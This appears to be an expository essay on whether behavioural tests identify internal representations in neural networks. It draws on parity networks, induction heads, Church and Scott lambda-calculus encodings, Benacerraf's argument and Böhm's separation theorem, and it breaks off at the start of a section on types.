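# Behavioural definitions of concepts, and whether behavioural tests identify internal representations in neural networks

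## Extension, procedure and the question of what a test shows

A behavioural definition of a concept picks out its instances by what they do. Logicians have defined even truth values and numbers this way, in the Church encodings, where "true" is any function that returns the first of two options. Researchers looking for a concept inside an artificial neural network reason similarly. They specify what a part of the network would have to do, find a part that does it, and conclude that the part represents the concept. The strength of that inference depends on what the tests covered and what the definition required.

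Parity is a simple case for asking whether a network that answers every question about a concept correctly contains a representation of it. A string of 0s and 1s has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to determine parity. Each network read a string one bit at a time and carried forward a state of six numbers, which it updated after each bit. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy on strings of six bits. To find out which of the six numbers held the parity, the researchers ran a network on two different beginnings of a string, replaced some of the numbers in one run with the matching numbers from the other, and checked whether the final answer was the one expected from the beginning that supplied the replacements. In ten networks, replacing two numbers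 produced the expected answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Nineteen networks needed three replacements to pass that threshold, and one needed four.

The counts show that the layout differs among the 30 networks, which nobody could have learned from the answers. They leave open whether the networks compute parity in different ways, because two networks could follow the same procedure while one of them spreads its parity bit over more units.

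### Extension and the two senses of "intension"

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of everything the term is true of. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which perhaps apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. The extension of a function is its full table of inputs and outputs. For parity on six-bit strings, that table has 64 rows, and the 30 networks share it.

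The usual word for what extension leaves out is "intension", which has two quite different uses. The logician Rudolf Carnap treated an intension as a function from possible circumstances to extensions. He modelled a circumstance as a "state-description", a list that contains, for every atomic sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of "human" and "featherless biped", which actually apply to the same beings but apply to different ones in other state-descriptions. The same is true of "has a heart" and "has a kidney", since one can describe a creature that has one organ and lacks the other. According to the account of Carnap in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, two sentences have the same intension exactly when they are equivalent in every state-description.

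Carnap's function is still too coarse to separate algorithms. Simon McGregor compares "there are seven biscuits in the jar" with "the number of biscuits in the jar squared, plus five, is fifty-four". The two are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, so Carnap's function is the same for both, yet someone might believe the first and have no view on the second. Philosophers call a distinction between necessarily equivalent contents hyperintensional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021).

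Computer scientists often use "intension" differently, to mean a procedure. Arbital's *Intension vs. extension*, an entry on an explainer site, defines the intension of a concept in an AI system as the code or statistical pattern that determines whether a thing falls under the concept. The test "does 2 evenly divide x?" is an intension in this sense, and the even numbers are its extension. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, applies the same idea to people: the intension of his concept of a tiger is the neural pattern that determines whether a visual signal comes from a tiger. Moschovakis gives a formal version in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, which starts from Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a name refers to and how the name presents it. As the title indicates, Moschovakis pairs sense with algorithm and denotation with value.

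Two procedures for computing parity show the difference between extension and procedure. One keeps a single bit, sets it to "even" at the start and flips it at every 1. The other counts the 1s and, when the string ends, checks whether the total is divisible by two. They return the same answer for every string, and arithmetic is the same in all possible circumstances, so they share both an extension and an intension in Carnap's sense. They differ in their intermediate states. The flipping procedure is in the same state after reading 0000 as after reading 1100, while the counting procedure holds 0 after the first and 2 after the second. Someone who inspected the counter mid-string could work out the parity from the number it held, but would not find the parity itself until the last step.

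### Three grades of agreement

A network can therefore agree with a definition to three degrees: on the inputs that somebody tested, on all inputs, which means it has the right extension, or in procedure, which means it reaches its answers in the way the definition describes. Each degree of agreement guarantees the ones before it, but not the ones after it.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes devices that show the difference between matching a target on one test, matching it on every input, and using the same procedure. The target is a machine with two internal bits, one input bit, and an output that copies one of the internal bits. A replay device records the target's outputs for one chosen starting state and one chosen stream of inputs, then plays them back in order. Its outputs match the target's on that stream, but it plays the same recording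 on any other stream. A table stores the right output for every possible history of inputs, so it always matches the target, but nothing inside it corresponds to two bits acting on each other over time.

The set of "all inputs" depends on the concept. There are only 64 six-bit strings, so 64 tests exhaust the concept of six-bit parity. If the concept is the parity of strings of any length, the same tests are a tiny sample, and a network that passes them all may fail on seven-bit strings.

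*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a well-known model of human choice made by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But the match breaks when small changes in wording alter a task's meaning for people but not for the model, and Centaur often still fits people's choices when its instructions are missing or misleading. The paper calls Centaur "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition. Weak equivalence is the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's term for computing the same input-output function. "At most" looks right, because a match that fails under rewording is only agreement on a range of tested inputs.

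Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Agreement in procedure is a weaker condition. A laptop and a recurrent network that both compute parity with the bit-flipping procedure agree in procedure, even if their basic operations differ.

Two systems can match exactly on every input and still differ internally. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a feed-forward chain, in which the signal travels along a single path and never returns. When the input is set and the output is read two steps later, both systems give each answer with exactly the same probability, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. A recording from one interior unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The researchers stress that the equality holds only at that delay;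 another recording or an intervention breaks it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a method for deciding whether two networks implement the same algorithm without needing a description of that algorithm. It proves that similarity between the networks' representations is necessary and sufficient for equivalence as the paper defines it. A positive result would show that the two networks match, but would not by itself show whether either of them flips a bit or keeps a count.

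### Activations, features and parts

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers that the units produce, change from input to input. In the parity networks, the six numbers of the running state are activations.

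A feature is a quantity that can be computed from the activations by a simple map, such as the activation of one unit or a weighted sum over several, and that someone proposes as a unit of the network's computation. Researchers often find candidates with a probe, a small model trained to read a concept's value from the activations. They also use the word "feature" more loosely, which causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability by a philosopher, collects passages in which researchers use it both for things inside a network ("features are connected by weights") and for things in the world that a network detects, such as a dog's snout. To separate these uses, the essay borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries it, and its content, which is what it is about.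 A weighted sum of activations is a candidate vehicle, and the oddness of the string would be its content.

Testing a whole network requires only its inputs and outputs. A part is harder to test because it receives and returns activations, and its contribution shows up only when the rest of the network is running. The rest of the network is then the part's context, and changing that context may change the result.

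*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must activate when the model processes instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition is active each time the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it used to get right. Both conditions concern what the part does, so they are easy to test, but they are also a little too easy to pass. A unit could supply a constant on which all of the network's arithmetic relies. It would be active during every addition, and removing it would ruin every addition, even though it has no more to do with adding than with multiplying.

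### Behavioural and mechanistic definitions

The interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan has argued that many disputes about AI systems come from mixing up two kinds of definition. Behavioural definitions sort things by properties observable from outside in particular situations, while mechanistic definitions sort them by the internal mechanism that produces those properties. Behavioural definitions are easier to check and work even when nobody understands the mechanism. A correct mechanistic definition is more useful once found, because it helps people predict how a system will respond to new inputs or to damage to a component.

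Chan's main example is the induction head. Transformers, the current type of language model, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head gives weights to earlier positions and brings over information from those with high weights. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. If "blue fork" appeared earlier and "blue" now appears again, they make "fork" more likely as the next token.

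*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises the model's score for that token (copying). In ordinary prose, a head might promote "fork" just because the word is plausible in context, so the test uses random tokens.

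The mechanistic definition came from the same group's earlier work on two-layer models and involves a pair of heads. A "previous-token head" in the lower layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "fork" records that "blue" preceded it. When "blue" appears again, the induction head in the higher layer matches it to the record at "fork", attends there and copies "fork" to the output. Olsson and colleagues adopted the behavioural definition because this sort of analysis is much harder in large models, which have other kinds of layer between the attention heads.

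An attention head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head through more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of an alternative mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds information about position to each token. When the current token is "blue", a head in an earlier layer finds the previous "blue" and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The outputs on repeated text are the same, but the earlier head passes on a position instead of the identity of the preceding token.

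A head can also pass a test but behave differently on inputs outside it. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passes their test on random tokens and also works across English, French and German versions of a passage, attending to the word that should come next in meaning even where the word order differs. Its copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally, so a stricter cut-off might have excluded it. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay that builds on Chan's distinction, gives a clearer example. Four heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 rank in the top tenth on both scores, but when the model completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name, two of them move the name to the output while the other two feed an intermediate set of heads. The essay suggests that some heads fall back on induction when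 the tokens are random and contain no more useful pattern.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, moderately disagrees with that deflationary view. He thinks most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that this points strongly to the underlying circuits. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives his view some support. It ranked heads by how much they copy single tokens and by how much they copy whole meaningful units, and found little overlap at the top of the two rankings. This suggests that the heads are specialised, but doesn't show how they work.

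Recent papers still rely on the behavioural scores, with varying care. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses them to rule heads out. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of the 1,024 heads pass both tests, and none of the ten heads that carry a user's opinion is among them. Ruling heads out this way is safer than ruling them in, because a head with the two-head mechanism should also show the behaviour, so a head that lacks the behaviour probably lacks the mechanism. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses prefix matching alone as a "behavioral proxy" for a mechanistic identification, which it describes as showing both prefix matching and copying. Olsson and colleagues had used those same two properties for their behavioural definition.

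One also cannot infer what a network's heads do from the behaviour of the whole network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component that performs the copying explicitly. At 1.7 billion parameters, they predict the repeated half of a random sequence almost perfectly at every length, whereas ordinary models get worse as the distance grows. Yet they contain far fewer induction heads than ordinary models, 4 against 13 to 15 at a length of 128. Someone judging only by how well the models copy would probably have guessed that they contained more.

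### The inference

To realise a concept is to be an internal state that plays the role the concept's definition lays down. Given that meaning, the step from passing tests to realising a concept is a valid argument, and any doubt about it has to attach to one of its premises:

1. A role defines the concept. For parity the role could be a table of answers or a particular procedure, and the choice fixes which grade of agreement the definition requires.
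2. The tests cover that role. Repeated random tokens cover literal copying, for instance, and leave translation out.
3. This internal state passes the tests, and the context around it is not doing the work.
4. Therefore this state realises the concept.

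## Booleans and numbers defined by what they do

The first premise of that argument, that a role defines the concept, is easiest to examine when someone has written the role out exactly. The logician Alonzo Church did this for truth values and whole numbers in the lambda calculus, a notation he invented in the 1930s in which everything is a function.

### Lambda notation

The calculus has three kinds of expression, or "term". The first is a variable, such as x. The second is an abstraction, λx.M, which is the function that takes an input x and returns M. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input. The third is an application, M N, which is the function M applied to the input N.

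Computation in the lambda calculus is substitution. Applying λx.M to N means replacing x with N in M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) starts with an example that uses ordinary arithmetic, in which (λx. x² − 2x + 5) 2 becomes 2² − 2·2 + 5, which is 5. The arrow → below marks one substitution step. A term is in normal form when no more steps are possible. Some terms never reach a normal form. For example, (λx. x x)(λx. x x) turns into itself at every step. A term has at most one normal form, whatever the order of the steps.

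Every function takes a single input, so a function of two inputs is written as a function that returns another function. For instance, λa.λb.√(a² + b²) gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle. It returns λb.√(9 + b²) when applied to 3, and that function returns 5 when applied to 4. By convention, M N P means (M N) P.

Renaming a function's input variable doesn't change the function, so λx.x and λy.y are the same term. But substitution can go wrong when two variables share a name. The function λx.λy.x returns its first input and ignores its second. Applying it to a variable named y by careless substitution gives λy.y, which returns the second input. Renaming the inner variable to z first prevents this and gives λz.y.

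A lambda term is closer to a procedure than to a table of inputs and outputs. The functions λx.(x + 1) and λx.((x + 2) − 1) return the same output for every input, but the basic rules of the calculus are not enough to prove them equal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Booleans

Church's booleans are functions of two inputs:

```
true  = λx.λy.x
false = λx.λy.y
```

The point of this choice becomes clear when one tries to write a conditional. "If b then M else N" has to come out as M when b is true and as N when b is false. But b applied to M and N already does that, so "if" only has to pass its inputs along:

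```
if = λb.λt.λe. b t e
```

Pierce (2002), in *Types and Programming Languages*, reduces the case where the condition is true, one substitution at a time:

```
if true M N
= (λb.λt.λe. b t e) true M N
→ (λt.λe. true t e) M N
→ (λe. true M e) N
→ true M N
= (λx.λy.x) M N
→ (λy.M) N
→ M
```

*Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (Selinger, 2008) defines "if" as λx.x, the function that returns its argument unchanged. This works because the boolean itself selects one of the two branches.

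Negation should give false when b is true, and true when b is false. One therefore offers b those two options in that order:

```
not = λb. b false true

not true
→ true false true
= (λx.λy.x) false true
→ (λy.false) true
→ false
```

"a and b" has the value of b if a is true, and is false otherwise:

```
and = λa.λb. a b false

and true false
→ (λb. true b false) false
→ true false false
= (λx.λy.x) false false
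→ (λy.false) false
→ false
```

Selinger gives another way to write "and", λa.λb. b a b, which returns a if b is true and b itself if b is false. It agrees with "a b false" on all four combinations of booleans, so the two terms have the same extension, but they follow different procedures. Their results can differ when an input is not a boolean. If a is false and b is the endless term (λx. x x)(λx. x x), "a b false" can return false without evaluating b, while "b a b" never finishes. Cecchetti (2025), in *λ-Calculus Encodings*, warns that "all bets are off" when the inputs are not booleans.

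### Numerals

The Church numeral for n takes an operation f and a starting point x, and applies f to x n times over:

```
0 = λf.λx. x
1 = λf.λx. f x
2 = λf.λx. f (f x)
3 = λf.λx. f (f (f x))
```

To get the successor of n, let n do its work and then apply f once more. To add m and n, apply f n times to x, and then m more times to the result:

```
succ = λn.λf.λx. f (n f x)
add  = λm.λn.λf.λx. m f (n f x)
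```

Here is 2 + 3 in full. The numerals use the variables g and y to avoid a clash with the f and x of "add".

```
add 2 3
= (λm.λn.λf.λx. m f (n f x)) 2 3
→ (λn.λf.λx. 2 f (n f x)) 3
→ λf.λx. 2 f (3 f x)
= λf.λx. 2 f ((λg.λy. g (g (g y))) f x)
→ λf.λx. 2 f ((λy. f (f (f y))) x)
→ λf.λx. 2 f (f (f (f x)))
= λf.λx. (λg.λy. g (g y)) f (f (f (f x)))
→ λf.λx. (λy. f (f y)) (f (f (f x)))
→ λf.λx. f (f (f (f (f x))))
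= 5
```

Adding 2 and 3 takes six substitutions, without looking up a sum. The three f's from the numeral 3 end up inside the two f's from the numeral 2.

The numeral n applies a function n times, so a program can use it to repeat any function. Lambda Lab's *Curiosities and lore*, a chapter of course notes that accompany an online lambda calculator, gives the example 3 not true, which becomes not (not (not true)), or false. The function λn. n not true is therefore the bit-flipping procedure for parity. It starts from true, flips it n times, and returns true exactly when n is even.

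### What kind of definition this is

Selinger says that a term M represents a function on the natural numbers if, for every choice of inputs, M applied to the numerals for those inputs reduces to the numeral for the right answer. This definition does not restrict how M reaches the answer. Cecchetti also defines addition as λm.λn. m succ n, which applies succ m times, starting from n. It represents addition just as well as the term above.

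Pierce asks what it means to say that Church numerals represent numbers. He answers that if a program calculates with numbers and returns a yes or a no, replacing each number and arithmetical operation with its lambda term doesn't change the result.

He needs an answer of this sort because, under the evaluation rules he uses, numerals often come out in the wrong form. Like most programming languages, his does not evaluate the body of a function until something calls the function. The successor of 1 then stops at

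```
λs.λz. s ((λs'.λz'. s' z') s z)
```

which is not the term for 2. Pierce treats it as 2 anyway, since it gives the same result as 2 for any pair of inputs. For 2 × 2 the leftover is several lines long, and he finds out what it is by applying it to the language's ordinary successor operation and ordinary 0. The result is 4. This is a behavioural test in the strict sense: it looks only at what the term returns. It also covers just one operation and one starting point, whereas the definition of a numeral covers all of them.

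Church's definitions specify only what a boolean or a number does for whoever uses it, not what it is made of. The programming language Smalltalk takes the same approach to booleans. It has no built-in "if". Instead, it has two classes of object, True and False, and each accepts two blocks of code. True runs the first block and False runs the second. A programmer could write a third kind of object that runs the first block and also keeps a private tally of how often it has done so. The rest of the system could use this object as true, and by the behavioural definition it would be true as long as nothing reads the tally.

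A definition for a classifier specifies when the answer is true. For example, a number is even when 2 divides it. One can state that rule, and write a program that checks it, without mentioning what anybody will do with the answer. Church's definition of true, by contrast, specifies only what happens to the answer, not when to return it. The term λx.λy.x is the same whether it came from a check that 4 is even or from a check that a door is shut.

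The two kinds of definition can give different results for the same program. One program might correctly compute whether each number is even but never use the result. Another might have a boolean that reliably selects between two branches, but a bug makes the condition that sets it wrong half the time. A test of when a state occurs would pass the first program and fail the second, and a test of what the state does would do the opposite.

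### False is zero

Put two of the definitions next to each other:

```
false = λx.λy.y
0     = λf.λx.x
```

The terms for false and zero differ only in the names of their variables, so they are the same term. "Take two things and return the second" and "apply f to x no times" describe the same function. It selects the second of two branches when used as a boolean, and when applied to the successor function and 2, it returns 2, as adding zero to 2 should. Selinger concludes that one has to know in advance whether to read a result as a boolean or a numeral. Lambda Lab's calculator prints both readings when it decodes the term.

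So the term λx.λy.y does not by itself settle whether it represents false or zero. In one sense it represents both in every program, since it would play either role if the program called for it. But a claim about a particular program is usually about the role the term actually has there, which depends on what the program does with it, so a program that only ever passes the term to "if" contains a false but no zero.

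The coincidence is partly an accident of Church's choices, and types can keep the two readings apart by making the programmer declare which one is meant. Similar ambiguity also occurs outside the lambda calculus. Pierce calls the coincidence a "pun" and compares it to assembly language, where the same bits can be an integer, a memory address or four characters, depending on how the program interprets them.

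### Scott numerals

Subtraction is harder than addition with Church numerals because a numeral can apply f again but has no way to remove an application. According to Selinger, Church believed that no lambda term could compute the predecessor of a number, until his student Stephen Kleene found one. The method is to count up from zero while keeping the previous value. The computation starts with the pair (0, 0) and repeatedly replaces (a, b) with (b, b + 1). The numeral 3 applies this step three times, giving (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the first member of the last pair is the predecessor, 2.

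The logician Dana Scott encoded numbers differently. A Scott numeral takes an option for the case where the number is zero, and a function to apply to the predecessor where it is not:

```
0      = λz.λs. z
succ n = λz.λs. s n
```

Scott's 3 therefore contains Scott's 2 and supplies it on request. As *The Scott encoding*, a web tutorial, shows, the predecessor takes one line:

```
pred = λn. n 0 (λm.m)

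pred 3
→ 3 0 (λm.m)
→ ... → (λm.m) 2
→ 2
```

With Scott numerals, addition is the harder operation. They have no built-in repetition, so a program needs its own way to repeat steps as it takes the number apart one step at a time.

Scott numerals fail the test for Church numerals. Given an operation f and a starting point x, Church's 0 returns x, but Scott's 0 returns f. Reversing the order of the inputs fixes 0 but not the other numerals. For example, Scott's 2 then returns f applied to Scott's 1, so f has been applied once instead of twice, and to the predecessor of 2 instead of to x.

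It seems better to say that Church defined one interface to the numbers, meaning one way for a program to use them, and that the concept of number is wider. If the role Church gave the number two were its definition, a program using Scott numerals would contain no two even though it gets all its sums right, which is hard to accept. The test for repetition is a sound test for Church numerals, but failing it shows only that a term is not a number in that form. The same caution would apply to anyone searching a neural network for counts. *The Scott encoding* adds another interface, in which a number is a list of booleans representing its binary digits.

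The change of interface moves the pun as well. Scott's 0 is λz.λs.z, which is Church's true.

### Swapping true and false

According to *The Scott encoding*, true returns the first input rather than the second for historical reasons. Programming languages commonly number false as 0 and true as 1, so the natural order would put false first, but Church's choice became standard and the tutorial keeps it to avoid confusion.

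The opposite choice works equally well if one changes the operations to match. "If" has to offer its options in reverse order, and the other definitions follow from it:

| | Church's convention | Swapped convention |
|---|---|---|
| true | λx.λy.x | λx.λy.y |
| false | λx.λy.y | λx.λy.x |
| if | λb.λt.λe. b t e | λb.λt.λe. b e t |
| not | λb. b (λx.λy.y) (λx.λy.x) | λb. b (λx.λy.y) (λx.λy.x) |
| and | λa.λb. a b (λx.λy.y) | λa.λb. a (λx.λy.x) b |
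| or | λa.λb. a (λx.λy.x) b | λa.λb. a b (λx.λy.y) |

The term for "not" is the same in both columns, but the terms for "and" and "or" are swapped. Someone who found λa.λb. a (λx.λy.x) b in an unfamiliar program could not tell whether it computed "and" or "or" without knowing which boolean the program uses for true.

The swap has to cover everything that produces or reads a boolean, including tests such as "is this number zero?" and the step that turns the final boolean into a printed word. A complete swap leaves every printed answer unchanged. But if a programmer exchanges the two booleans and leaves "and" in its old form, "true and false" comes out true.

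Behaviour therefore identifies the pair of booleans together with their operations, up to the swap. The swap doesn't matter to someone who wants only the program's answers, but it does matter to anyone who finds λx.λy.x stored in a program and wants to know whether it records a yes or a no. To find out, they must trace the term forward to something whose meaning is already settled, such as a printed word, or back to the condition that produced it. The same problem arises in interpreting a network unit that is high for even strings and low for odd ones.

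### Benacerraf's argument

Philosophers of mathematics had met the problem of rival encodings before, with sets in place of lambda terms. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their parents then tell them which of the sets they already know are the ones that other people call numbers. For both children, 1 is the set whose only member is the empty set, ∅. For Ernie, the successor of x contains x together with all the members of x. For Johnny, it contains x and nothing else. So they have different sets for 3:

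```
Ernie:   3 = {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}
Johnny:  3 = {{{∅}}}
```

The two children, Ernie and Johnny, can both prove the laws of arithmetic and count marbles, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie says it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones, while Johnny says the only member of 17 is 16. The ordinary people they ask don't know the answer.

Benacerraf argues that each child's account yields the laws of arithmetic and explains counting, which is all a correct account of number has to do. But the accounts assign different sets to 3, and 3 cannot be two different sets. If it were one set in particular, there would have to be some reason to think so. The accounts differ only in ways that have no connection with how anyone uses number words, so no such reason exists. He finds that the most respectable rival, Gottlob Frege's proposal that 3 is the class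 of all three-membered classes, has no better claim to be correct. He concludes that numbers are not sets.

He then extends the conclusion from sets to objects of any kind. Any suitable series of things would serve as the numbers, so there is no more reason to identify 3 with one object than with another. To be 3 is just to come after 2 and 1, and before 4, 5 and the rest. When objects do the job of numbers, he argues, "the whole system performs the job or nothing does".

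Church had justified his numerals in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The λ-Calculus and Type Theory* reports his remark that one may identify the natural numbers with these functions because the functions form a progression, an endless series that has a first member and a next member after each one. Scott's terms also form a progression, so the two encodings are related much as Ernie's and Johnny's sets are.

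The claim about the whole system also holds for Church numerals. One can test a single Church numeral by giving it an operation and a starting point, but only after settling on Church's interface for all the numerals. Benacerraf makes the same point about written numbers. The expression "10" means two in binary and ten in decimal, and nobody can tell which without knowing the series it belongs to.

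Besides the right structure, Benacerraf's account of the numbers required that one be able to calculate which of two numbers is greater. To show why, he describes a series that alternates between the code numbers of logically valid formulas and the code numbers of all the other formulas. The series is a progression, so it has the right structure. But no general method can tell which formulas are valid, so nobody could recite the series in order or reliably compare two places in it, and it would be useless for counting. Benacerraf later gave up the requirement, but the example still shows that two series can have the same structure while a computer can use only one of them.

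On Willard Van Orman Quine's view of number, the existence of many equally good candidates shows that mathematicians are free to choose among them, not that numbers aren't sets. Frege's question "What is a number?" was about finding something to do a certain job. Any progression does that job, so one may take Ernie's sets, call them the numbers and lose nothing. Benacerraf accepts this practice but objects to describing it as a discovery about what 3 was all along. Quine can agree, since someone who chooses freely hasn't claimed to discover anything. The remaining issue is whether a number word must refer to the same thing before and after the choice. Quine can set that question aside, while Benacerraf thinks it is what the claim "3 is a set" was about.

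On either position, it is not arbitrary which numerals a given program contains. Church's 3 and Scott's 3 work equally well for arithmetic, but a program that adds with Church's "add" needs Church's numerals and goes wrong with Scott's. The two 3s are different terms in normal form, so by a theorem of Corrado Böhm, some context gives different results for them.

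## When behaviour in every context fixes the term

A context that separates Church's 3 from Scott's 3 is easy to find. Apply each numeral to two constant functions, one that always returns false and one that always returns true:

```
Church's 3:  (λf.λx. f (f (f x))) (λw.false) (λw.true)
             → ... → (λw.false) (...) → false

Scott's 3:   (λz.λs. s 2) (λw.false) (λw.true)
             → ... → (λw.true) 2 → true
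```

The Church numeral 3 ends by calling its first input, and the Scott numeral 3 ends by calling its second. Böhm proved in 1968 that any two different terms behave differently in some context, provided both meet a few exact conditions. Among terms that meet those conditions, behaviour in every context therefore identifies the term.

### Contextual equivalence

A context in the lambda calculus is a term with a hole in it, written ⟨·⟩. The trial above used the context ⟨·⟩ (λw.false) (λw.true). Filling the hole of a context C with a term t gives the program C⟨t⟩. *Interaction Equivalence* (Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues, 2024) reports that Morris introduced the standard notion of program equivalence in 1968. It is behavioural equivalence with every context permitted, so t and u are contextually equivalent if, for every context C, C⟨t⟩ finishes exactly when C⟨u⟩ finishes.

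Observing only whether a program finishes is enough to tell true from false, because a larger context can turn any difference between them into a difference in stopping. Suppose C⟨t⟩ returns true and C⟨u⟩ returns false, and write Ω for the endless term (λx. x x)(λx. x x). The larger context C⟨·⟩ (λx.x) Ω selects λx.x and stops when t is in the hole, and selects Ω and runs for ever when u is.

One context is enough to show that two terms differ, but proving them equivalent is hard because the argument must cover infinitely many contexts. Accattoli and colleagues point out that it takes real work to prove even that a term is equivalent to the result of its next substitution step.

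### Böhm's theorem

Both terms have to be closed, meaning that every variable in them belongs to some λ. They also have to be fully reduced, which asks for slightly more than the normal form of the previous section. No substitution step may remain, and neither may an "η-step", which shortens λx.M x to M when x doesn't occur in M. Given two different terms A and B of this kind, and any two results P and Q that one cares to name, there is a list of closed terms N₁, …, Nₖ such that

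```
A N₁ ... Nₖ = P
B N₁ ... Nₖ = Q
```

Barendregt (2018) states the theorem in this form in *Gems of Corrado Böhm*. The context only needs to be a list of inputs.

The parity procedure from the previous section, which applies a numeral to "not" and "true", separates 2 from 3, because it returns true for 2 and false for 3. It cannot separate 2 from 4, since both numbers are even, but another list of inputs can. Starting from 3 and taking the predecessor twice leaves 1, while taking it four times leaves 0 (the predecessor of 0 is 0). Two further inputs turn 0 into true and any other numeral into false:

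```
2 pred 3 (λw.false) true → ... → 1 (λw.false) true → ... → false
4 pred 3 (λw.false) true → ... → 0 (λw.false) true → ... → true
```

Böhm's proof shows how to find the inputs. A fully reduced term consists of some λ's, then a variable, then the inputs to which that variable applies, each of which has the same shape. The term is therefore a tree with a variable at every node. *Self-aware Computing*, a web page by Ben Lynn with a working implementation, compares the two trees from the top down until they differ. If they have different variables at some node, the context replaces both variables with functions that discard their inputs, one returning P and the other Q. If the variable is the same but has more inputs in one tree, a similar method uses the difference in number. Otherwise the difference lies deeper, inside one of the inputs, and the context replaces the variable with a function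 that selects that input. For a variable with two inputs, that function is one of Church's booleans.

The difficulty is that one variable may have to play two parts. Barendregt gives this pair of terms, where I is λx.x and ω is λx.x x:

```
A = λx.λy. x y (x I y)
B = λx.λy. x y (x ω y)
```

The only difference is between I and ω. To get there, x must select its second input at the outer place and its first at the inner place, and the context can supply only one term for x. The solution is to supply a term that puts off the choice. Let "pair" be λa.λb.λz. z a b, which holds on to two inputs until a selector arrives:

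```
A pair 0 false true
→ ... → (λz. z 0 (pair I 0)) false true
→ ... → pair I 0 true
→ ... → I
```

The same inputs reduce B to ω. Four more inputs finish the job:

```
I true (λw.true) false 0 → true (λw.true) false 0
                         → ... → (λw.true) 0 → true
ω true (λw.true) false 0 → true true (λw.true) false 0
                         → ... → true false 0 → ... → false
```

Lynn found this harder to program than published sketches of the proof had led him to expect. When two variables both need the postponing trick, giving them the same replacement can erase the difference between the terms. In his example, λx.λy.λz. x (y (x (y x))) and λx.λy.λz. x (y (x (y y))) become identical when x and y have the same replacement. His program avoids this by giving them replacements that hold different numbers of inputs.

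The recipe starts from the text of both terms. Someone who can only apply a term and observe the result knows that a separating context exists for each rival, but cannot use the recipe to find it. The theorem therefore shows that behaviour contains enough information to fix the term, but not how to collect that information.

### What the theorem fixes

Any term with a normal form also has a fully reduced form. Some context separates two such terms if and only if their fully reduced forms differ, so among these terms, behaviour across all contexts determines the fully reduced form.

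A single context can also distinguish more than two terms. Böhm and his students later showed that for any finite list of terms with different fully reduced forms, one list of inputs sends each term to any result we choose for it. Someone who knew that a term was one of fifty such candidates could in principle identify it with a single trial. This can fail for an infinite list. Barendregt reports that an infinite set of terms is separable in the corresponding sense exactly when its members can serve as a system of numerals, with a successor, a predecessor and a test for zero.

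The theorem also rules out any coarser notion of equality for these terms. Suppose somebody decides to treat two terms A and B as equal although their fully reduced forms differ. Some context X turns A into true and B into false, so true now equals false. But then any two terms P and Q are equal, since

```
P = true P Q = false P Q = Q
```

This corollary is well known. *The Maximality of the Typed Lambda Calculus and of Cartesian Closed Categories* proves a counterpart for a typed calculus, which needed a separate proof because the usual one builds its contexts from terms that break the typing rules.

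Böhm's contexts can break other rules too, and this affects what "every context" means. The two terms for addition in the previous section, λm.λn.λf.λx. m f (n f x) and λm.λn. m succ n, have the same extension as functions on numbers. Their fully reduced forms differ, however, so some context must separate them. One way is to give them λa.λb.true in place of the first number, 0 as the second, and then false twice:

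```
(λm.λn.λf.λx. m f (n f x)) (λa.λb.true) 0 false false
→ ... → (λa.λb.true) false (0 false false) → ... → true

(λm.λn. m succ n) (λa.λb.true) 0 false false
→ ... → (λa.λb.true) succ 0 false false
→ ... → true false false → ... → false
```

The term λa.λb.true is not a numeral, and the two adders become equivalent if a programmer permits only numerals as inputs. Behavioural equivalence therefore depends on which contexts one permits, and strange inputs can sometimes reveal a difference in procedure between two functions with the same extension.

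### Types and parametricity

The usual purpose of a type system is to forbid strange inputs. Types also give a guarantee that is in one way stronger than Böhm's.

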